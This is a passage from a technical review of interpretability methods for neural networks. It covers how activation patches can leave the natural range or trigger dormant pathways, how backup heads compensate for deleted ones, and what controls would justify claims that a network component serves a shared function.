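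The measure of divergence was the earth mover's distance, which is how far, on average, the points of one set must move to match another. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. This doesn't invalidate the methods, because some divergence has no effect on the claim a researcher wants to test.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

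If the next layer's weights $W$ ignore a direction $v$, then $Wv = 0$ and

$$W(h+v) = Wh.$$

Moving the activation along $v$ can take it far outside its normal range without changing what the layer computes. Grant and colleagues call this harmless, but only for claims about the layer as a whole. The individual products of weights and activations change, though their sum does not, so a claim about a single weight could be wrong.

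Divergence is harmful, or "pernicious" in the paper's terms, when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that natural inputs leave silent. In the paper's worked example, three units add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. The patch adds the average difference between classes A and B to each class B activation.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
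|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first input, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second input, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch makes the network classify both class B inputs as class A. For the first input, the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. For the second, it comes from unit 1, which the network normally uses for class A. The same patch can therefore succeed through different units on different inputs.

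When Grant and colleagues moved the patched activations to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations, the score fell to 0. They take this to confirm that divergence caused the change of class. But the nearest mixture is the average of the two class A activations, and an average of natural activations can itself be unnatural. This network gives that average a score of 0 as well.

A hidden pathway can also have effects that the test doesn't reveal. Grant and colleagues extended the example with a third answer, C, which depends on a signal from the context. On natural inputs the signal must exceed 1.25 to produce C, but after the patch on the first class B input it only has to exceed 0.75. A researcher who tested the patch only in contexts with a signal below 0.75 would miss this change.

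### Training a swap to stay in range

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to the training of the swap. For each swap, they averaged natural activations that have the values the swapped activation should have, such as the first number from the source and the second from the base. If $\hat h$ is the swapped activation and $h_{CL}$ is this average, the penalty is

$$\tfrac12\lVert \hat h - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\,\frac{\hat h\cdot h_{CL}}{\lVert\hat h\rVert\,\lVert h_{CL}\rVert}.$$

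The penalty is lowest when the two vectors match in both length and direction. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this penalty a small weight reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

In an artificial task with ten classes, they trained using only a modified penalty that covers just the coordinates that affect the answer. Divergence fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy was about 99.7% with ordinary training and 99.9% with the penalty. The penalised swaps were also more accurate when trained on one group of classes and tested on another, which is the more useful result. Across these runs, greater divergence in training correlated with lower accuracy on the new classes.

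The penalty reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway. They tested the benefit for new classes only in artificial settings.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Two years earlier, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had argued that swaps along a learned direction are especially prone to this problem. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, two different patches both change the output to 5:

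| What the researcher patches | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| An equal mixture of the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The third unit carries the signal in the intact network. The first unit is disconnected (the output ignores it), and the second is dormant (it is 0 on every input). Patching along a mixture of the first two units shifts the base along that mixture until it matches the source. The difference between source and base comes from the disconnected unit, but part of the shift goes into the dormant unit, which the output reads.

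Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small on the task Sun and Toneva also used, completing sentences about John and Mary at the store. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that encodes which name comes first. They searched once in the hidden activations of an MLP that earlier researchers had found unimportant for this task, and once in the residual stream just after it. In the table, 100% means that a patch removed the model's average preference for the right name, and higher values mean it reversed the preference.

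| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect disappeared when they removed the part that the MLP's output weights ignore. That part can't affect the answer by itself, so they concluded that the MLP direction was driving a dormant pathway. They regard the residual-stream direction as genuine.

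Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the term "illusion". They argued that natural activations often vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a correct direction may have an ignored part too. In the copying network, removing the ignored part from the third unit's direction reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8. The direction that Makelov and colleagues call genuine therefore seems to fail the test.

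This result depends on the length of the vector that remains. Restoring that length to 1 gives an output of 5, the full effect, although Wu and colleagues left the vector shorter and stated that restoring its length would make the result worse. The misleading direction also gives 5 when its length is restored, because the output of this network reads only one direction. At the shorter lengths, the genuine direction gives 1.8 and the misleading one 2.6. Neither version of the test singles out the misleading direction here. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output weights can read up to 768 directions.

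Wu and colleagues also objected to the evidence from GPT-2. They consider a patch that changes only 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, and point out that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing half of the preference. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share such a task, so three shifts of this size could together change the answer. Both positions are reasonable, because Wu and colleagues are concerned with whether the patch controls the final answer, while Makelov and colleagues are concerned with whether it contributes to it.

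A further experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on factual recall, is weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues note that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may just return the source's answer.

### What later work has settled

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to test whether training would find them. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers can switch them off to see whether a successful patch depended on them. They trained distributed alignment search on the altered models, using a task that requires choosing "he" or "she". For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81–100% of the successful patches worked mainly through the planted pathways. The share varied with the task and was at most 7% for matching verbs to subjects in GPT-2. Training can therefore find a hidden pathway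 when one is easier to use than the network's own mechanism.

Measuring how far a patched activation is from natural ones doesn't reliably show whether a swap is misleading. In the pronoun task, two such distances did worse than guessing at identifying successes that depended on planted pathways, because the patched activations in those cases tended to be closer to natural ones than those in genuine successes. The copying network shows how this can happen. Its natural activations all have the form $(t, 0, t)$. The genuine patch produces (1, 0, 5), 2.83 from the nearest natural activation, while the misleading patch produces (3, 2, 1), only 2.45 away. The genuine patch's larger distance is harmless because the output ignores the first unit.

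Liu and Chen had more success by looking at later layers. They held each later MLP neuron within the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, then measured how much of the patched model's preference disappeared. This worked well for three kinds of pathway but was much less reliable for the fourth, in which every neuron stays within its own range and only the combination is unnatural. The point (1, 1) is unnatural in the same way, since each coordinate separately reaches 1 somewhere on the disc.

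In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes of standard methods depended on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception came when Liu and Chen prevented distributed alignment search from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of its 154 successes at matching verbs to subjects then seemed to depend on neurons outside their range. These results suggest that the problem is rare in ordinary use, but only for the kinds of pathway the detection method can find. That method detected 80–94% of the planted cases with neurons outside their range, but at most 2.6% of those with unnatural combinations.

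Researchers can also compare swapping a learned direction with swapping the whole site, which involves no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that the effects of a site's perpendicular parts add up to approximately the effect of the whole site. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the answer in the opposite direction. In six small models, directions from distributed alignment search had a larger effect than the whole site at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Most of the excess disappeared when the training aimed for the whole site's effect instead of rewarding ever larger changes.

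This comparison supports Makelov and colleagues' suspicion of the MLP direction, which removed 46.7% of the preference when the whole MLP removed none. But their genuine direction also had a larger effect than the whole residual stream, 140.7% compared with 123.6%. In the copying network, the misleading direction has the same effect as the whole site, so there is no excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that their check measures the size of an effect and doesn't establish whether the direction is the right one.

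The later work supports Makelov and colleagues' claims that the problem can occur and that training tends to exploit it, but it hasn't shown that dormant pathways explain most successful patches. Wu and colleagues' objection to the word "illusion" still has force when a researcher claims only that a direction can control the answer, but much less when the researcher claims that the network itself uses that direction.

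### Strength as dosage

A swap can also leave the natural range because it is too strong. Yeast geneticists know both versions of this problem, since a multicopy suppressor rescues a mutant only in excess and the human gene UROS is toxic when yeast makes too much of its product. In a network, the researcher can control the dose with a multiplier $\alpha$:

$$h^{*} = h(b) + \alpha\,\big(h(s) - h(b)\big).$$

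A dose of 0 leaves the base unchanged and a dose of 1 is the ordinary swap. On the disc, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, a dose of 2 gives (2, −1), which is 2.24 from the centre. Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

Overshooting can activate a hidden pathway even if the direction was trained before the pathway was planted. Liu and Chen trained some directions on the original models, planted the pathways, and then applied the directions at strengths between 0.2 and 4. In the two Pythia models, 39–63% of the successes in the pronoun task came mainly through the three more visible kinds of pathway.

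Deletion is also a dose, though researchers rarely choose its size. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place deletions and swaps on one scale, where a full swap is a dose of 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the base and 1 on the source. A swap moves it by 2 and deletion, which sets it to zero, moves it by 3, so deletion is a dose of 1.5. If the activations are 10 and 8, deletion is a dose of 5, so the same deletion code can produce very different experiments.

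### Mismatched norms and layer normalisation

The norm of an activation is its length as a vector. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that norms grew exponentially with depth in every model tested, and attributes this to each layer adding to the residual stream. A patch of length 10 is half as long as an early activation of length 20, but only a twentieth as long as a later one of length 200. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets the strength of a patch as a fraction of the activation's norm.

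Even a patch that changes only one signal can weaken the others through layer normalisation, the rescaling step before each attention or MLP block. In its simplest form, this step divides the activation by a measure of its size. If a stream holds 3 in one direction and 4 in another, its length is 5, and dividing by the length gives 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose a patch raises the 3 to 30:

| First signal | Second signal | First after rescaling | Second after rescaling |
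|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 300 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

After the first increase, the next block receives the second signal at only a sixth of its former strength, even though that signal hasn't changed. A later failure could come from this loss rather than from the patched signal. The second increase hardly affects the first signal, so a tenfold dose can add almost no benefit while further weakening everything else.

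On natural inputs the rescaling varies little, so Makelov and colleagues could treat it as nearly constant, but it can matter for patches. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector added at layer 24 improved performance less than one added at layer 25. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that training a vector to act just after layer 25's first rescaling step largely closed the gap. The effect isn't always large. When Ahmad and colleagues altered one or two neurons in each of four models, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they examined in later components.

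### Why measure several doses?

Suppose two parts have these effects on an answer that changes when the effect exceeds 1:

| Dose | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Part B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The full curve shows that only part A has any effect at a dose of 1, which is the actual difference between the two inputs. A single patch at a dose of 4 would make the parts look equivalent.

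Ahmad and colleagues measured such curves while four language models judged statements true or false. They altered the few neurons that carried most of the judgement and recorded how much later components contributed to the answer. The contributions followed nearly straight lines between the base and source values. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65–91% of the variation at doses left out of the fit, depending on the model. The contributions levelled off beyond a full swap.

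A strong patch could even give a neuron's contribution the wrong sign. In the intact Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one late neuron contributed −5.7, opposing the correct answer. As the patch grew stronger, the neuron's contribution rose to +8.7. A researcher who measured only the strongest patch would conclude that this neuron supports the correct answer.

An ordinary prompt can also serve as the natural reference. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) compares patches meant to induce a feeling with text meant to do the same. For gratitude, the weakest patch had less effect than the text and the strongest had more. For a feeling of lacking control, every patch tested, even the weakest, had more effect than the text. With the strongest patch, the scoring program could read only 72% of the answers for gratitude and 77% for lack of control.

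Theory gives another reason to include small doses. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a proof by Taimeskhanov and colleagues that, under simplifying assumptions, the first-order change in a model's general prediction error is zero. The harm from small doses should then grow roughly with the square of the dose, so halving the dose would cut the harm to about a quarter.

A smooth curve still doesn't prove that a patch uses the normal mechanism. In the copying network, patching either the third unit or the misleading direction at dose $\alpha$ gives an output of $1 + 4\alpha$, so the two curves are identical. The difference shows in the second unit, which is 0 on every natural input but $2\alpha$ after the misleading patch.

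## How does redundancy hide or imitate shared function in a network?

Deleting a head changes the input to every later layer, and some later parts then contribute more than before. Researchers call this self-repair. It resembles the compensation seen in mutant zebrafish when genes related to the mutated one become more active, but the network's weights stay the same and the change happens within a single run. Self-repair can lead researchers to underestimate how important a deleted part was or overestimate how well a replacement works.

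### The discovery of backup heads

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about John and Mary at the store. Three heads in late layers, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and raise its score. When the researchers deleted these heads, eight others that had contributed little made up for much of the loss. They called these backup name movers. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that later layers also compensate when a whole attention layer is missing. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

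In 2024, Rushing and Nanda described two mechanisms that need no dedicated backup. One is layer normalisation, the rescaling step that weakens other signals when one becomes large. Deleting a signal therefore strengthens the others, even though their sources output the same values as before. The other is anti-erasure, in which parts that normally cancel some of a head's output cancel less once the head is gone.

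Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the name movers again. They used the margin between the logits of the right name and the repeated name, where logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities. They also calculated how much each group of heads contributed directly to the margin:

| | Intact model | Without the three primary heads |
|---|---|---|
| Three primary name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
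| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Margin of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

Parts other than heads make up the rest of the margin. Deleting the primary heads removes a contribution of 2.52 but lowers the margin by only 0.28. The backups' contribution rises by 1.11 and that of the other heads by 1.16, so the backups account for less than half of the repair, although some of both increases may come from the final rescaling. A head that normally favours the wrong name can help restore the answer by favouring that name less.

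A second measurement suggests that much of the repair happens outside the backup group. Gong and colleagues deleted the primary heads and fixed selected other heads at their outputs from the intact network, so that those heads could not respond to the deletion. Fixing the eight backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Fixing eight heads chosen by a gradient-based score, none of them a known backup, lowered it by 1.36.

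### A dormant backup can look irrelevant

Suppose a network's output is

$$y = q + (1-q)\,b,$$

where $q$ is the signal from a primary part and $b$ is the signal from its backup. A third part, $n$, has no effect on the output. All three signals are normally 1, and deleting a part sets its signal to 0.

| What the researcher deletes | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Backup | 1 |
| Irrelevant part | 1 |
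| Primary part | 1 |
| Primary part and backup | 0 |
| Primary part and irrelevant part | 1 |

In the intact network, the backup and the irrelevant part have the same activation, and deleting or slightly adjusting either one has no effect. Any score based only on these three measurements therefore rates them equally. Gong and colleagues use essentially this network to prove that such scores can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part.

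The proof doesn't cover every clue in an intact network. In GPT-2 Small, the backup heads attend to the right name 5.8 times as strongly as other heads do on average, so a researcher who knows what name movers do could find most of the backups by measuring attention to that name.

Conditional co-ablation doesn't require this knowledge. The researcher chooses a primary set $S$ and deletes each candidate $u$ twice, once from the intact model and once from the model without $S$. The score is the growth in the candidate's effect:

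$$\mathrm{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_0 - z_u\big).$$

Here $z$ stands for the logits, and its subscript shows what the researcher has deleted, with 0 for nothing. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change $v$ in the logits:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}_x\sum_k p_k\,(v_k - \bar v)^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the intact model's probability for token $k$ and $\bar v$ is the average change, weighted by those probabilities. Subtracting $\bar v$ removes shifts that affect all logits equally, since these leave the probabilities unchanged. A head that matters equally with and without the primary set scores 0, as does an irrelevant head. A dormant backup gets a positive score.

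### How well does the score find backups?

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads outside the primary set and checked where the eight known backups fell. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would give 0.5 on average.

| Basis for ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of deleting the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
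| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of deleting the head after the primary set | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. Even so, only four of the eight top-ranked heads were known backups.

The test also somewhat favours conditional co-ablation, because Kevin Wang's group had identified the backups by deleting the primary heads. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list of five likely backups using only the intact model. Conditional co-ablation reached an AUC of 0.983 on this list, compared with 0.444 for single deletions.

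The result depends on deleting the right heads. The controls were the 16 sets, out of 5,000 random sets of three heads, that best matched the primary set in depth, damage to the task and overall change in output. Deleting the control sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40, against about 0.94 for the primary set, so a general disturbance of the same size doesn't reveal the backups. Layer normalisation doesn't explain the result either. When the rescaling was fixed at its values from the intact network, the backups kept 81% of their growth and the AUC rose to 0.983.

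The evidence that the method finds the whole backup mechanism is weaker. The researchers deleted the primary heads along with the method's top eight, and compared the margin with its value after they deleted the primary heads and the known backups. The two differed by 0.99 on average. When eight random heads replaced the method's top eight, the difference was 1.24. Deleting the primary heads and known backups lowers the margin by only 1.30, so 0.99 is a large difference, though the researchers describe the match as close.

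They also tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family on copying repeated random sequences. The primary set was each model's four strongest induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Deleting ten more heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as deleting ten random ones. However, conditional co-ablation was the best of six selection methods in only four of the eight models, and a gradient-based score from the intact models did slightly better on average (6.86 compared with 6.70). These models have no documented backup heads, so greater damage may only mean that a method found other important heads, not backups.

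In a more direct test, the researchers deleted a primary set, held single heads at the outputs they had in the intact network, and measured how much repair was lost. The score's rank correlation with this loss was positive in 11 of 12 combinations of primary set and prompt form, but averaged only 0.12.

### What an interaction term measures

If $c_i$ is the damage from deleting part $i$ and $c_{ij}$ the damage from deleting parts $i$ and $j$ together, their interaction is

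$$J_{ij} = c_{ij} - c_i - c_j.$$

Yeast geneticists make a similar comparison when they look for synthetic lethality, although they usually multiply fitness values instead of adding damage. For the name movers, the single effects of all eleven heads add up to 0.67, but deleting them together lowers the margin by 1.30. Treating the primary heads and the backups as two parts gives

$$J = 1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = 0.72.$$

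Larger groups can have interactions that don't appear in any pair. Gong and colleagues prove that removing the primary set changes a candidate's effect on the logits by the sum of all its interactions with members of that set, including interactions with several members at once. Their score captures this sum without measuring each term, although terms with opposite signs can cancel. In GPT-2 Small, a version of the score that used only pairs did nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.927.

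The sign of an interaction shows how damage combines:

| Arrangement | Delete A | Delete B | Delete both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Each part supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| The task needs both parts | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A positive interaction doesn't show that two parts compute the same thing, because they may support the same answer with different information. Suppose one head detects the plural from "these" and another from "dogs". In a sentence that begins "These dogs", the model still produces a plural verb if either head is removed, but fails if both are. In a sentence that begins "The dogs", the first head doesn't help.

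The choice of measure can also create an interaction. Suppose the correct answer has a margin of 1.5, and two heads each contribute 1 to it. Deleting one head leaves a margin of 0.5, so the answer stays right, while deleting both leaves −0.5 and makes it wrong. Measured by accuracy, each single deletion does 0 damage and the double deletion does 1, so the interaction is +1. There is no interaction when damage is measured by the margin, because each single deletion does 1 and the double deletion does 2.

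Researchers disagree on which sign indicates redundancy. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examines Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov deleted groups of three internal features associated with the same biological pathway. The joint effect on later features averaged 0.59 of the sum of the single effects, which Kendiukhov calls redundancy. But parts that do different jobs can produce the same pattern. If a flower needs two genes to make purple pigment, losing either one makes it white and losing both makes it no whiter, so the joint effect is half the sum. The one group in the study that mixed two pathways had a ratio of 0.56, slightly lower than the single-pathway average.

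A group of components can look redundant when its members' small individual effects simply add up. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used GPT-2 Small's weights to identify a group of 30 heads that includes its five induction heads. Fixing the outputs of all 30 at their averages removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated sequences, compared with 60.8% for the induction heads alone. Wang attributes the difference to redundant machinery in the other 25 heads, which have almost no effect individually. But if each of those heads contributed about 1.4 percentage points, their effects would add up to the same difference without any interaction.

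### Redundant pairs and replaceable pairs

An interaction of zero doesn't rule out a shared function either, as the artificial network in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* shows. It has three redundant pairs, two replaceable pairs (a working part and its idle duplicate) and three complementary pairs, which work only when both members are present. The measure of damage is the average squared change in the network's output probability, divided by that probability's normal variance.

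The redundant pairs have positive interactions, meaning that deleting both parts does more damage than the two separate deletions added together. In a replaceable pair, deleting the idle duplicate along with the working part should add no damage, because the duplicate had not taken over. The interaction is then zero, and only substituting the duplicate for the working part reveals that it can do the whole job.

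The study also tested whether a learning program could discover these relationships from limited experiments. In each of 20 networks, the program received the results of all 24 single deletions, 56 of the 276 possible pair deletions and eight substitutions, and predicted the rest. It got the interaction's sign right for 58 of 60 redundant pairs, but for only 18.3% of complementary ones. It also ranked the replaceable pairs far better than single deletions could.

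Adding the single effects still gave the best predictions overall, with an average error of 0.004 compared with the program's 0.027, because most pairs don't interact. On cases chosen for their interactions, the error was 0.054 for adding and 0.028 for the program. A researcher who tested additivity only on randomly chosen pairs would probably conclude that it holds and miss the redundant pairs.

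### When a backup covers for a bad substitute

Suppose a network needs a total of 4 at some point. Head A normally writes 4, and a later backup writes whatever is missing.

| In head A's place | It writes | Backup writes | Total | Total with the backup held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, or a perfect substitute | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A poor substitute | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

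The poor substitute passes the ordinary test because the backup supplies three quarters of the total. In the artificial network, a useless replacement for one member of a redundant pair should likewise pass because the other member still works. The same replacement for the working part of a replaceable pair would fail because the idle duplicate doesn't take over by itself.

Gong and colleagues did not try substitutes for the name movers, but their measurements show how large the error could be. GPT-2 Small keeps 2.29 of its margin of 2.57, or 89%, with nothing in place of the primary heads. A substitute that wrote nothing useful would therefore pass a test that required 85% of normal performance.

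Dividing by the damage from deletion, as Chen and colleagues do, shows when a substitute is no better than nothing. But the backup still affects the score, because the score compares the substitute with a network that has already compensated for the deletion. If a substitute reduced the damage from 0.28 to 0.14, its score would be 0.5, although 0.14 is only about 6% of the 2.52 that the primary heads normally contribute.

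Redundancy could also make a good substitute fail. If a backup is suppressed only by the exact form of head A's output, it may remain active when the substitute supplies the same information in another form. The network would then receive that information twice, which could harm its performance, much as too much of a working protein can harm yeast.

### Why patching and deletion can disagree

Sometimes patching a part, meaning copying in its activation from another input, changes a network's answer, but deleting the part doesn't. This can happen even if no backup replaces the deleted part, because patching tests the difference between the part's values on two inputs, while deletion tests its whole value on one. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* gives an example in which a network adds up contributions and chooses between two answers by the sign of the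 total. The total on the base input is −1, and two or more parts each contribute −0.5 on the base and 1 on the source input. Patching any one of these parts from the source into the base raises the total to 0.5, which changes the answer. Deleting any one of them raises the total only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same.

The paper attributes this disagreement to redundancy, but a single part can produce the same numbers. Suppose the network always adds −0.5 to that part's contribution, so that the total is −1 on the base and 0.5 on the source. Patching then gives 0.5 and deletion gives −0.5. Deletion leaves the answer unchanged because that answer is the network's default, and no other part takes over.

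An experiment with a small trained transformer leaves the same uncertainty. The network looked up a value in a list, using a key given either plainly or in a fixed code, with a marker to show which. A search found only one site, the output of the first layer's MLP, where patching between the two formats was enough to change the answer. Patching there changed 85% of the answers on new pairs. When the researcher removed the relevant directions from the weights that feed this site, the network still answered 57% of the coded questions correctly. Nearly all its errors came from reading the code as a plain key. The site affects decoding, but these results don't show whether another part of the network can also decode.

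### Many circuits for one behaviour

Redundancy also makes it harder to find the complete circuit for a behaviour. Suppose either of two connections is enough for a task. A program that removes connections one at a time will discard whichever it tests first, because the other still works, and must then keep the second. Testing them in the opposite order gives a different circuit for the same network.

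Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied this problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word that had followed an earlier sequence of five words. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a control mixture. They used a program that removes connections one by one, and ran it three times for each model and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

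The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. The difference between bands was real but small compared with the variation between runs.

Makou and colleagues tested whether the models handled rare and common words differently by starting with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and adding those found in only one. Specialised additions should have helped mainly with words from their own band, but these helped 81–97% as much with words from other bands, depending on the model. Connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. When the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules, the same methods did detect separate mechanisms.

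Deleting any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%, so each circuit as a whole appeared necessary. The other circuits couldn't compensate because deleting one also deletes most or all of the core it shares with them. A necessary circuit can therefore contain many connections that the network doesn't need.

The way researchers test a circuit can hide these differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from each component in the circuit, even those the search removed. In the Pythia models, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

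The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common ones, but circuits found with common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the connections in the circuits for common words. On a second task, matching verbs to subjects, the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models, transfer worked better from common words to rarer ones.

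## Which controls would justify a claim of shared function in a network?

A researcher can show that deleting a head harms a behaviour, that the head's activation contains relevant information, and that putting the activation back repairs the harm. None of this shows that the activation would do the same work in another prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, treats these as four separate kinds of evidence:

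- **Necessity:** deleting the head damages the behaviour.
- **Readable information:** a simple classifier can tell from the head's activation what kind of question the prompt asks.
- **Repair in the same prompt:** after a deletion, restoring the head's own activation from an intact run on that prompt brings the answer back.
- **Transfer to another prompt:** copying the head's activation from a prompt that asks for one operation into a prompt that asks for another makes the model perform the first operation.

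### A head that passes three tests and fails the fourth

Quirke searched three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for heads that matter for one kind of question, such as arithmetic, comparing numbers or working out clock times. For each head, Quirke set the output to zero, measured how much the log-probability of the right answer fell, and subtracted the largest fall on any other kind of question.

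In Qwen2.5-7B, deleting the five heads chosen for clock times lowered the right answer's natural log-probability by 1.875 nats, leaving its probability at about 15% of its former value. The largest loss on another kind of question was 0.486 nats. The leading head mattered mainly while the model processed the question. Restoring it at prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at answer positions repaired 6%. The detailed results suggest that the 82% refers to the damage from deleting this head alone. Restoring all five heads at prompt positions repaired 72% of the 1.875-nat loss.

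Quirke then copied the leading head's state from one prompt to another. "What time is it 3 hours after 4:00?" requires addition, and the same question with "before" requires subtraction. If the head carries the operation, copying its state from the first prompt into the second should make 7:00 more likely. In tests of this kind, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, which looks like a partial transfer of addition.

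In the control, the source and target prompts required the same operation in different contexts. The source's answer still rose by 1.338, with no operation to transfer. Subtracting this from the rise in the main test leaves −0.129, so that rise is not evidence that the swap transferred addition. Answers in the wrong format also became more likely. The head is in the first layer, where heads operate directly on the encoded words, so its state probably carries over much of the source prompt's content.

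Seven other heads or groups of heads also passed the repair test but failed to transfer an operation cleanly. In Llama 3 8B, restoring one head repaired all the damage that deleting it had caused on questions about digits, but moving its state to another prompt changed the source answer's log-probability by only 0.001. A classifier could identify the kind of question from the selected heads with 76–93% accuracy, but random heads from the same layers separated the kinds of question at least as well.

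The full transfer test covered roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions per type. It examined heads but not MLPs, and many of its results lack confidence intervals.

### Can the test detect a transfer when there is one?

A failed transfer means little unless the same procedure succeeds when a transferable state exists. For this positive control, Quirke used function vectors, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built as follows:

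1. Give the model prompts with worked examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and average each head's output at the last position.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show the task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much more likely the right answer becomes.
3. Add together the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects. The sum is the task's function vector.

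Adding the vector to a prompt without any examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the largest Llama 2 model's from 8.2% to 83.8%. Todd and colleagues counted only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten examples. The vector therefore triggers an ability the model already has rather than supplying it.

In Quirke's study, a function vector raised success on comparison questions from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt didn't specify the comparison. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, success stayed at zero with the same vector. The failed head transfers were also attempted under this harder condition, so the vector's success in the easier condition can't validate them.

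In a second positive control, for the harder case, Quirke trained a two-layer transformer three times to add or subtract, depending on a cue, and give only the last digit. All three networks learned the task perfectly, but only one stored the operation in a compact state at the cue's position. In that network, adding the average difference between the two operations raised the rate of switching from 0.04 to 0.94, while the best random vector of the same length reached 0.33. The other two had no strong compact state, so they couldn't be used to test whether the method would detect one.

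Both positive controls changed the residual stream, while the failed transfers changed the outputs of attention heads. Quirke therefore concludes only that the four kinds of evidence can disagree, not that the models lack a transferable state. A further test used the residual stream of Qwen, on problems such as $(a \pm b) \times c$. Adding the vector that separates plus from minus never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts in each direction, which puts the true rate below about 11% with 95% confidence. However, the vector hardly affected the output in one direction, so that half of the result is weaker.

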